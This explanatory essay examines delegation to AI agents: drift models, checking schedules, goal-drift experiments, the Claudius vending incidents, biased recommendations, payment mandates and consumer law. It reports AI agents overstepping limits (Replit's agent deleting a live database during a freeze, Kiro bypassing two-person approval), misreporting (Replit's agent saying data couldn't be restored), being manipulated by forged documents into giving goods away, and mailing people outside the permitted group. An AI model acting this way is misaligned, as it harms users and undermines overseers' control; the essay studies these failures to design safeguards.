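Bengt Holmström set out the standard model of delegation in 1977. Ball and Gao use its simplest version as a running example in *Benefiting from Bias* (2023). The right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agent knows this number, but it prefers an action that is higher by a fixed amount b, its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the right action and the one taken, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss.

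For example, suppose a customer needs somewhere between 0 and 100 gigabytes of mobile data a month. Her agent knows how much she needs but always prefers to buy 10 gigabytes too many, so b is 0.1. If she lets it choose freely, she loses b², or 0.01. If she chooses without its information, her best guess is 50 gigabytes, and her average loss is 1/12.

She can also let the agent choose anything up to a cap of 1 − b, here 90 gigabytes. When she needs less than 80, the agent still buys 10 too many. When she needs more than 80, it buys 90, which is anywhere from 10 too many to 10 too few, and the average loss in this range is b²/3. Her overall loss is therefore:

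(1 − 2b)·b² + 2b·(b²/3) = b² − 4b³/3

| Arrangement | Average loss | When b = 0.1 | When b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses freely | b² | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| The principal chooses uninformed | 1/12 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| The agent chooses up to a cap of 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

With the smaller bias, almost all the benefit comes from using what the agent knows. Letting it choose freely cuts the loss by 88 per cent compared with guessing, and adding the cap cuts the remaining loss by only 13 per cent. With the larger bias, free choice is worse than guessing, but using the agent under a cap is still better. In this version of the model, no other set of permitted actions does better than the cap, as long as b is below one half.

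A short list of acceptable contracts can work better than a cap when the customer knows what the few good outcomes are. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which only two actions can be right. Suppose the customer needs 40 gigabytes in months when she works at the office and 90 when she works from home. With a cap of 90, the agent buys the right amount in the home months but 50 in the office months. If she allows only the 40 and 90 packages, it buys 40 in the office months, because 40 is closer than 90 to the 50 it prefers, and her loss falls to zero.

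Ball and Gao add the case of an agent that has to make an effort to learn the right answer. The principal may then do best to forbid the choice the agent would make without investigating, so that it has a reason to investigate. In the data example that choice is 60 gigabytes, the average need plus the agent's bias. An AI agent may skip this work because its provider limits how much computing it can use on each task, and if it hasn't read the customer's old bills, it might well choose a middling package.

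### How often to check

In the standard model, the principal knows the agent's bias, and the bias stays the same. The extension below, which is original to this reference, lets the bias grow and uses assumed numbers.

Suppose a check costs c and returns the bias to zero. The bias then grows by g an hour while the agent takes n acts an hour, so after t hours each act loses (gt)². Over an interval of T hours these losses add up to ng²T³/3. With the cost of one check included, the average cost per hour is:

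ng²T²/3 + c/T

Checking less often saves on checks but lets more drift build up. The cost is lowest when:

T = (3c / (2ng²))^(1/3)

If the agent acts eight times faster, the best interval between the principal's checks halves, and the agent takes four times as many actions in each interval.

The bias might instead grow by a fixed amount with each act. A faster agent then drifts more per hour, and the best number of acts between checks is the same at any speed, so an agent that acts eight times faster needs eight times as many checks per hour.

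In the table, a slow agent takes 60 actions an hour, and its bias grows by 0.01 an hour. Each check adds a loss of 0.5, about the same as six uninformed decisions in the delegation model.

| Agent | Best interval between checks | Acts between checks | Checks in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 acts an hour | 5 hours | 300 | 2 |
| 480 acts an hour, bias grows by the hour | 2.5 hours | 1,200 | 4 |
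| 480 acts an hour, bias grows with each act | 37.5 minutes | 300 | 16 |

Someone with half an hour a day to spare could probably manage four checks but not 16. Quicker checks would help her only modestly, because a check that takes an eighth of the time is worth making only twice as often. The model also assumes that every check finds and corrects all the drift, which is optimistic because people who review agents' work often miss problems much worse than drift.

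### Drift in incident records

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for failures of this kind in two public databases of AI incidents. They selected 695 of 3,754 records in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people, defining agents broadly enough to include many chatbots. They sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, with some incidents in more than one. They also separated cases where a person took part in each step from those where the agent acted alone between points of contact.

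| Type of failure | All incidents | Person involved at each step | Agent acting by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour drifted from the agent's role or the user's current wishes | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Authority given for one purpose carried over to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| The agent went beyond the current task | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| All 695 incidents | 695 | 453 | 242 |

Microsoft's chatbot Tay drifted within 16 hours of its release in 2016, becoming racist and abusive as it adapted to what users told it. Authority can also carry over from a person to an agent, as when Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights. The most common of these failures happens without any build-up. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31.

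Drift appears in 8 per cent of the incidents, and agents go beyond the task in 38 per cent. The low figure for drift does not show that it is rare. A newspaper can easily report an unwanted purchase, but it is unlikely to report that an agent has slowly become worse at choosing electricity tariffs, and the user may never find out. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the counts, partly because the cases where agents acted alone are mostly recent and involve more capable systems. When they sampled 280 of the records their search had passed over, 23 were relevant, which suggests that the databases held more than 200 others. None of the 695 incidents involved an agent acting for parties with conflicting interests, such as a shopping agent whose provider earns commission from the shop.

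Such records also cannot show why an agent diverged from the person it acts for, because several causes are usually present at once. Experiments can separate these causes better.

### A vague mandate

An agent may drift from what its principal wants because she never wrote it down. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small asset manager in Hong Kong whose agent had to email quarterly results to clients. The firm could lawfully write only to current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing. In the main comparison, 14 of the 415 people in its records met all three conditions. A manager then sent six messages complaining that the agent was reaching too few people, but none of the messages gave it permission to write to anyone else.

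In 15 runs, the agent's instructions stated the three conditions in one sentence. In another 15, they described its job only as helping the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. The model, data and manager's messages were the same. The agent wrote to ineligible people in four of the runs with the conditions stated and 13 of the runs with the vague instructions, including one in which it reached 220 people.

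Even with clear instructions, the agent searched the records for people outside the permitted group in all 15 of those runs, though it usually decided against writing to them. Anyone who looked only at the emails would have missed these searches. In the worst runs, the problem was the list of recipients. Each email was accurate and properly written, so a reviewer who approved them one by one would have had no reason to object.

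Voroshilov also claims that the agent dropped whichever condition was easiest to relax, without regard to the law. The results don't fully support this. In one version of the records, dropping the investor condition would have raised the pool from 14 to 94, and dropping consent would have raised it to 140, but the agent dropped the investor condition and respected consent. It ignored consent in a different version, where dropping the investor condition would have added only 11 people. The agent may have given consent some weight, then abandoned it when nothing else would satisfy the manager.

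The experiment has other weaknesses. It mostly used one model, from DeepSeek, and Voroshilov wrote the messages, scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. Still, the gap between four runs and 13 is too large to put down to chance. The agent with vague instructions diverged from what the firm wanted but not from its mandate, since nobody had told it about the limits. A customer who tells her agent only to "get the price down" takes the same risk that it will handle her phone number in a way she doesn't want.

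### Accumulated context

An AI agent works from its context, which is text that includes its instructions, the messages it has received and a record of what it has done. As the agent works, the context grows and the original instructions become a smaller part of it.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent had instructions to maximise profit, but stakeholders sent it messages urging it to favour the environment. Over 30 steps, the older model GPT-4o-mini moved money away from the profitable shares. The newer models, all from 2025, kept to the profit goal apart from minor fluctuations.

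The team then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure before, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. The other models seem to have treated the earlier decisions as a pattern to follow. If a customer switches to a better agent halfway through a job, and the new agent reads the old one's notes, it may therefore pick up the old agent's habits.

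Wording made a difference here too. When the instructions didn't say that the goal covered shares the fund already held, GPT-5-mini failed to recover fully, and one more explicit sentence fixed this. The setting also mattered, since most models recovered from inherited drift in a second simulation, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room queue. Both simulations gave the agent a choice between two clear goals, which is simpler than most household errands.

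In one part of the study, agents had to pursue low emissions and then return to profit. Most models drifted more when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that in long conversations, models' answers moved away from the user's original instructions, but the gap levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

### Pressure from the other side

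The people an agent deals with can often gain by talking it out of its instructions. In November 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a vending business in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and put an agent called Claudius in charge of stock and prices. The reporter Joanna Stern described the next three weeks in an article carried by To Vima.

Claudius kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. One sent more than 140 messages back and forth with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a giveaway meant to last a day. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5,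 several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

In a second attempt, Anthropic used a newer model and added another AI agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. This worked until a journalist produced forged board papers purporting to suspend the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told the chief executive, which eventually accepted the papers, and everything was free again. The chief executive had no better way to check the papers than Claudius did.

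A vague mandate doesn't explain these losses. Claudius had instructions to generate profits, much like those Willison quotes in *Project Vend* from an earlier run in Anthropic's own office. The companies suggested that the agent lost track of its goals because its context had filled up with conversation. That may be right, but the number of messages rose along with the number of people trying to trick it, so we can't tell from this case which did more damage. The journalists were also unusually determined, and the model had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic sells. A phone company's sales agent would probably be less inventive than they were, but it would have a financial reason to keep trying.

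The models in the newsroom are now old. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. These shops and cafés are better evidence of the companies' confidence than of the agents' ability to resist a forged document.

### The provider's interests

The company that runs an agent may profit from choices its user would not make. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates the principal, who holds the mandate, from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. For most personal agents, the principal is the customer and the owner is a vendor, which may earn commission from a shop.

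None of the drift experiments gave a provider a financial stake, so they don't measure how much such a conflict of interest matters. The closest evidence comes from *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), in which agents steered richer users towards more expensive products. In about 325,000 trials, 13 models recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to 32 invented users. Requests such as "I have a meeting in Chicago" gave no hint of income, and every user had the same 200 options. The agents could look up the user's profile or read their email.

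Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Some of this may be good service, since people with more money may prefer a more comfortable seat. The gap is harder to defend when users asked for the cheapest flight. In those cases, the flights Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8.

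Nobody had told the agents to sell more, and no airline was paying them, yet their recommendations would have suited a provider that earns commission. Priyanshu and colleagues don't assume that the agents had any intentions. The agents had apparently learned to match prices to people. A user who was recommended the $336 flight couldn't tell whether her agent had misjudged her or its provider had made a deal with an airline.

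A price limit in dollars worked much better than the word "cheapest", almost closing the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The delegation model predicts this, since a cap is its remedy for an agent that aims too high. But part of the improvement was automatic, because the limit excluded about three quarters of the options and left the agents little room to treat users differently.

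Withholding information from the agents helped only if it was the right information. Withholding users' finances almost eliminated the gap for flights, but withholding employment details increased GPT-5.5's gap for insurance by 40 per cent, probably because it relied more on the financial details it still had.

### A principal who has changed her mind

An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still drift from the person it acts for if that person's goals have changed. Menon and colleagues came close to testing this by having models pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewriting their instructions to favour low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually adopted it.

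In the runs where agents had to return to pursuing profit after a phase of pursuing low emissions, many recognised the new goal but didn't fully carry it out. They put new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental ones they already owned. A household agent could make the same mistake after its user says she is moving abroad. It might stop signing new contracts but let the existing ones renew.

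Accepting correction can conflict with resisting pressure. In another test, the agent received a message immediately after its instructions telling it to pursue the opposite goal. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 kept to their instructions every time, while the Gemini models and standard Sonnet usually obeyed the message. Obeying would be right if the message came from a principal who had changed her mind, but not if it came from a salesperson. An agent therefore needs a reliable way to tell who is speaking, which Claudius lacked.

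All these tests also assume that somebody updates the agent. If a user drops a plan without telling her agent, the agent has no evidence that anything has changed. Few Habermolt users ever revised what their agents had written.

### Growth by the hour or by the act

Whether drift grows with time or with the number of actions seems to depend on its cause. Context builds up with each message and step, however long they take, so drift from this source should grow with the number of actions. The longer runs in Menon's study weakly support this. A principal's wishes, however, change over time as she loses her job or meets someone, regardless of how many emails her agent has sent. The evidence slightly favours growth with the number of actions for drift that arises inside the agent, which would make fast agents harder to supervise.

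But the evidence against steady growth of either kind is stronger. Newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, and *Drift No More?* found that drift levelled off. In Voroshilov's experiment, with the conditions stated, increasing the manager's messages from three to six raised the runs with a breach only from two to four out of 15, which could be chance. Claudius changed course abruptly, after particular conversations and documents.

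The right checks depend on the pattern of drift. If the slow agent's bias stopped growing at 0.03, the principal would lose at most 0.054 an hour by never checking it, but 0.1 an hour by checking every five hours, before counting any loss from drift. She would do better to get the mandate right at the start and repeat it to the agent from time to time. If drift comes in jumps, she should check after events that tend to cause them, such as a long exchange with a salesperson, a change of model, or a document from the other side that would alter the agent's instructions.

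### Where the comparison with human agents fails

Employers often deal with a conflict of interest by paying for results, as when an estate agent earns a percentage of the sale price. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an AI agent. A bonus can still influence the agent's provider, but only if someone can measure how well the agent served its user.

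Self-interest also makes human agents fairly predictable. An employer can guess that a worker will tend to do too little or claim too much, and can set rules accordingly. The AI agents in these studies erred in several directions. Claudius gave its stock to customers and gained nothing by it. Voroshilov's agent tried too hard to reach people. The agents in Priyanshu's study recommended flights that were $85 more expensive to wealthy users and $51 cheaper to poor ones than agents that knew nothing about the user did, though the poor users might have paid more for a direct flight. A cap protects only against an agent that errs on the high side, so a principal who doesn't know which way her agent will err can't rely on one.

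AI agents are easier to test than human ones in one respect, because a user can run the same agent again with one thing changed. She could ask for flights twice, giving the agent access to her email only once, and compare the prices. A human travel agent who knew what she earned couldn't forget it for the second search. Asking a rival company's agent may be less useful. In Priyanshu's study, the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models agreed closely about which users should see more expensive options, so they may share the same fault.

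The law normally requires a human agent to tell the principal anything important to the job. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds it reasonable to ask the same of AI agents, but points out that there is no settled way to determine what an AI agent knows. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) questions whether better tools for inspecting models would solve this and the wider problem of hidden information, because even a complete view of a model's internal states would not reliably reveal what it was trying to do. Inspection also takes time and money.

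## Whether authority can be limited, traced and taken back

A user can restrict her agent's actions even if she can't tell what it is trying to do. How much authority she can safely give it depends on whether those restrictions work and whether she can undo its mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a year without asking its user and gets two of them wrong, at $150 each. The mistakes cost her $10 if she can return both items for $5 each in postage, or $300 if all sales are final. Approving every purchase at a minute each would take her 100 minutes, worth $50 if she values her time at $30 an hour. That is more than the mistakes cost if she can return the items. If all sales are final, approval is worthwhile when she catches more than one mistake in six. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did slightly worse than that.

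### One purchase under the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to let shops and payment companies check that a user has authorised her agent's purchase. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. The protocol's "mandates" are signed digital permissions that cover only an order and its payment, much less than a principal's full instructions.

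AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of limited-edition gold trainers that cost $199. If the user is present, the agent finds the shoes and the shop sends a signed statement of the order, including the price and the 30-day return policy. The user sees the order on a screen run by ordinary software, not by an AI model, so the agent can't show her one thing and have her sign another. When she confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, she signs two permissions. One confirms the order to the shop, and the other allows the payment companies to charge her card $199. Both contain a code calculated from the shop's statement, so nobody can attach them to a different order.

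If she expects to be absent, she signs two "open" permissions beforehand. In the example, they allow one pair of these shoes in one size, from one named shop, for at most $200, within an hour. They also identify the agent's cryptographic key, so a thief who copied the permissions couldn't use them. The agent later signs the $199 order itself and sends its signature with the open permissions. The shop checks the item, and the payment companies check the price. A $205 payment would fail even if the agent had ignored its instructions.

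A user can also restrict which card the agent uses, when it pays, how often it buys and how much it spends in total. The total limit matters for repeated purchases, because permission to spend up to $200 a month for a year allows $2,400 of spending unless the user sets a lower total.

The limits defined so far would not fully protect the phone customer. They can hold her agent to $50 a month, but none covers the length of a contract. Developers can add new limits if they specify exactly how software should test them. Such a test is easy to specify for "no longer than a year" but probably impossible for "good customer service is worth a few dollars a month".

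The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop a malicious web page from manipulating an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent can still choose the worst option its user allowed, but it can't exceed the user's limits. The rule against using one permission for several orders is weaker. The agent must wait for a rejection before trying again, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to refuse duplicate orders. If they accepted ten orders under a $200 limit, the agent could spend $2,000.

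After the sale, the shop and its payment processor return signed receipts. Together, the documents show what the user allowed, what the shop offered, what the agent accepted and whether the payment went through. But the company that provides the agent may be the one that signs the user's permissions, as it is in the documentation's example. The record then proves only that the company vouched for her consent.

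### Who pays for a purchase the user did not want

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how to verify these documents in a dispute but leaves it to others to decide how to resolve it. Suppose the user asked for running shoes, the agent drafted a permission for gold trainers, and she approved it without reading it. The record would accurately show that she gave her approval, and this would count against her in a dispute.

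Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) criticises the protocol for not helping when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. In its example, a user tells her agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through her account, the agent's provider can show her instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be correct, but nothing connects the charge to the task she set. The agent may be using access she granted weeks earlier, and the shop can't see that today's instruction forbids a purchase.

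The article proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can enforce, such as a 15-minute search with no purchases. The payment protocol could do part of this, because a search-only task would produce no permission to pay. But this would stop a purchase only at shops that require that permission, and an agent with a saved card could still use an ordinary checkout page.

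The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would set conditions for agents that act for users. Their authority would have to be limited and revocable, and they would generally have to record their actions in real time. The bill would also direct NIST, the US standards institute, to identify or develop ways to verify that authority. According to Fortune, it doesn't expressly require records that are linked across the companies involved.

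In September, six banks including Bank of America and NatWest warned that AI shopping agents were advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They are concerned, among other things, that agents could steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection, according to a Reuters report in the Express Tribune, *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority she granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). They have a financial interest in clearer evidence because customers often go to their bank for a refund. But other payment companies are already moving ahead, as Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce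 standards?*

PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reports that major American banks are detecting and deleting third-party agents that act in customers' accounts without the bank's authorisation. A user's permission may therefore not be enough for her agent to pay a bill.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that users, providers, sellers and banks all want to avoid mistaken purchases, and that returns and disputed charges already deal with these mistakes. If a provider's agents caused too many, shops and banks could refuse to deal with those agents. This argument works better for obvious errors, such as a purchase at an absurd price, than for a phone contract that costs $3 a month too much. The customer may never notice the extra charge, and the phone company has no reason to complain.

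### When an agent's deal binds its user

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the two main ways a person can bind someone they act for (the principal). Actual authority comes from the principal. It may be express, as when the phone customer tells her agent to accept any one-year contract under $50, or implied, as when the task requires the agent to log in to her account. Apparent (or ostensible) authority comes from what the principal has led the other side to believe.

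Suppose the customer registers her agent with the phone company as authorised to manage her account, then privately tells it to sign nothing longer than a year. If the agent signs for two years, the company can argue that it reasonably relied on the registration, and her limit may not help her because the company never knew about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a chain of authority that the other side can verify, partly to reduce reliance on apparent authority. If the company had seen the one-year limit, it could hardly claim to have believed that the agent could sign for two.

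These rules developed for human agents, and it is uncertain how far they apply to software. Riedl and Desai point out that an agent in the legal sense agrees to act under the principal's control, which software does not do. But a contract made through software can be valid even if the software isn't legally an agent.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 American states have adopted, lets "electronic agents" form contracts. Massachusetts's version of Section 14 allows this "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that AI agents can probably make binding purchases for their users.

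The Act also offers some relief for errors. If a customer types 20 instead of 2 at an automated checkout that gives her no way to correct it, she may be able to cancel the order. That provision covers an individual's own error when using somebody else's machine, so it doesn't clearly help her if she asks her own agent for 2 and it orders 20.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) shows how a court may treat bargains made by software. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a cryptocurrency exchange broke its contract when it reversed trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether a mistake made the trades invalid, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, which always gave the same output for the same input. That test is harder to apply to an AI agent, because its developer can't foresee its bargains in the same way and its user wrote none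 of its code.

Official guidance was also scarce. *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, an American bank lobby, reported that federal and most state regulators had issued nothing specific on agents in consumer payments. In Britain, The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* says that liability for agents' purchases is unresolved and that a review by the financial regulator is expected to address it. A consumer whose agent ignores her limits therefore can't be confident that a court would release her from the deal.

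### Refunds and withdrawal

A user who can't cancel a purchase may still recover the money from her bank. Under American law, a customer who reports an unauthorised bank transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The cap rises to $500 if she reports it later but within 60 days, and after that there is no cap. The bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer.

The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the cap on a customer's losses may not apply if she gives her card or login to another person who then exceeds her permission. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as another person under this exception. Suppose her agent has permission to spend $200 and spends $900 from her account. If she reports it the next day, she loses at most $50 under the ordinary rule but could lose all $900 under the exception. The exception ends once she tells the bank that the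 transfers are no longer authorised, so telling only the agent to stop isn't enough.

Credit cards have a similar $50 cap, which doesn't cover spending by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority. The major card networks promise that customers won't pay for any unauthorised transactions, but that doesn't settle whether an agent's unwanted purchase is unauthorised. An agent might also choose a cheaper payment method without that promise, such as a cryptocurrency.

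European Union law deals with the same problem mainly by letting consumers change their minds. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires member states to allow electronic contracts, and requires online sellers to give consumers a way to correct errors before ordering. But national contract law decides whether an agent's acceptance counts as its user's. In practice, that question is often less urgent because consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without showing that their agent made a mistake.

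Since 19 June 2026, sellers who make contracts through a website or app have also had to provide a withdrawal function there. An agent could use it as easily as a person could. If the phone customer lived in the EU, she could cancel the contract her agent had signed, although she might have to pay for any service she had asked to start early.

An agent can also waive the right to withdraw from a purchase. Someone who buys a film or an electronic book loses that right if she agrees to an immediate download and acknowledges that she will lose it. Her agent might tick the box confirming this to finish the order. If the tick counts as hers, she can't withdraw, so her mandate should forbid the agent to waive withdrawal rights without asking her.

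### Whom the provider serves

In most of the United States, an estate agent who works for a home buyer but takes payment from someone else must tell the buyer and get her consent. The Consumer Bankers Association asks whether anyone owes a similar duty to the user of an AI agent. If neither the software nor its provider is legally an agent, the provider could earn commission from a shop without having to get the user's consent.

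American law against deceptive business practices may help. A provider that advertises its product as working for the user, while hiding payments from sellers, could be misleading her. She might also sue for breach of contract or negligence, but many online services require arbitration and prevent customers from bringing claims together. Few people would pursue a $36 overcharge alone, but a regulator could act for a million customers who had each lost that amount.

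The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, published in October 2026, describes agents as a "dream scenario" for surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set the price each customer pays. An agent that knows its user's salary and the most she will pay could be very useful to a seller. The payment protocol reduces this risk by sending her price limit to the payment companies instead of the shop. But a large shop may process its own payments, and the protocol allows one company to fill every role in a purchase. If the agent's provider also runs the shop, technical limits on sharing data offer little protection, and the user has to rely on a legal duty of loyalty.

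### Two limits that failed

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent still had access to delete the data, so the freeze depended on it following instructions. Wang and colleagues recount that the founder learned of the deletion afterwards. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

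Later that year, Amazon's agent Kiro was working on a bug with access inherited from an engineer. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro bypassed this control and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed badly configured access rights, not the AI. It could restore the service but could not give back the time lost by its customers, who had never dealt with Kiro.

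Both agents could do things the rules forbade. A household agent is like Replit's if its user tells it not to buy anything but leaves it logged in to a shop with her card saved. If she gives it her own password to the phone company's website, it is like Kiro, because it can do whatever she can, including changing her address or adding another line. A separate login that could read bills and send messages but not sign contracts would be safer. Backups also need to be kept where the agent can't delete them.

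### Comparing the limits

| Limit | Delay it adds | Harm it prevents | Harm it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | None for purchases under the cap | Large losses; with a total budget, many small ones too | Poor purchases under the cap; disclosure of private information |
| Expiry date | None until it passes, then a wait for renewal | Later misuse of old access; some acts on outdated instructions | Anything the agent does before that date |
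| Narrow permissions | None for permitted acts; a wait for anything else | Whole classes of act, such as signing or deleting | Misuse of the permitted acts |
| Veto window | The length of the window, for each act it covers | Bad acts that the user notices in time | Acts she misses or misjudges |
| Revocation | None until she uses it | Further acts, once everyone who relies on the permission knows | Acts the agent has already completed |

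The first three limits add little or no delay to ordinary work, so it makes sense to set them before asking the user to approve anything. They work best when something other than the agent enforces them. If the bank refuses payments over $200, the limit holds even when someone has manipulated the agent, whereas a manipulated agent may ignore a limit written only in its instructions.

A veto window is most useful for acts that the other limits allow but that would be hard to undo, such as accepting a non-refundable hotel booking rather than ordering returnable headphones.

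Revoking an agent's authority may not take effect everywhere at once. If the user cancels a permission in the agent's app, a shop that already holds a signed copy may not know. The payment protocol's documentation recommends giving users a way to manage active permissions, but does not cover managing them through a separate wallet or banking app. Similarly, if she has told her phone company to deal with her agent, the company may be entitled to treat the agent as acting for her until she says otherwise. She may have to notify the agent's provider, the phone company and her bank separately.

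Short expiry times make up for some of this. A permission that lasts an hour stops working within the hour even if nobody hears that she has cancelled it. If a permission allows $200 a month for a year and she tries to cancel after the first payment, up to $2,200 remains at risk until the payment companies find out. The protocol recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task.

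The phone customer could combine these limits by giving her agent a separate login, valid until Friday. The login would let the agent negotiate with this company and accept one contract of up to a year at no more than $50 a month. If the company's software enforced all of these limits, she would owe at most $600 under the contract, and less if she could withdraw. She might then reasonably let the agent sign without asking her.

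None of these limits would stop the agent from telling the company that she is willing to pay $50, and she couldn't take that back. She could instead tell it to settle for $45 or less and ask her about anything higher. The agent couldn't then reveal her real limit, but she might have to answer a question during her meeting.
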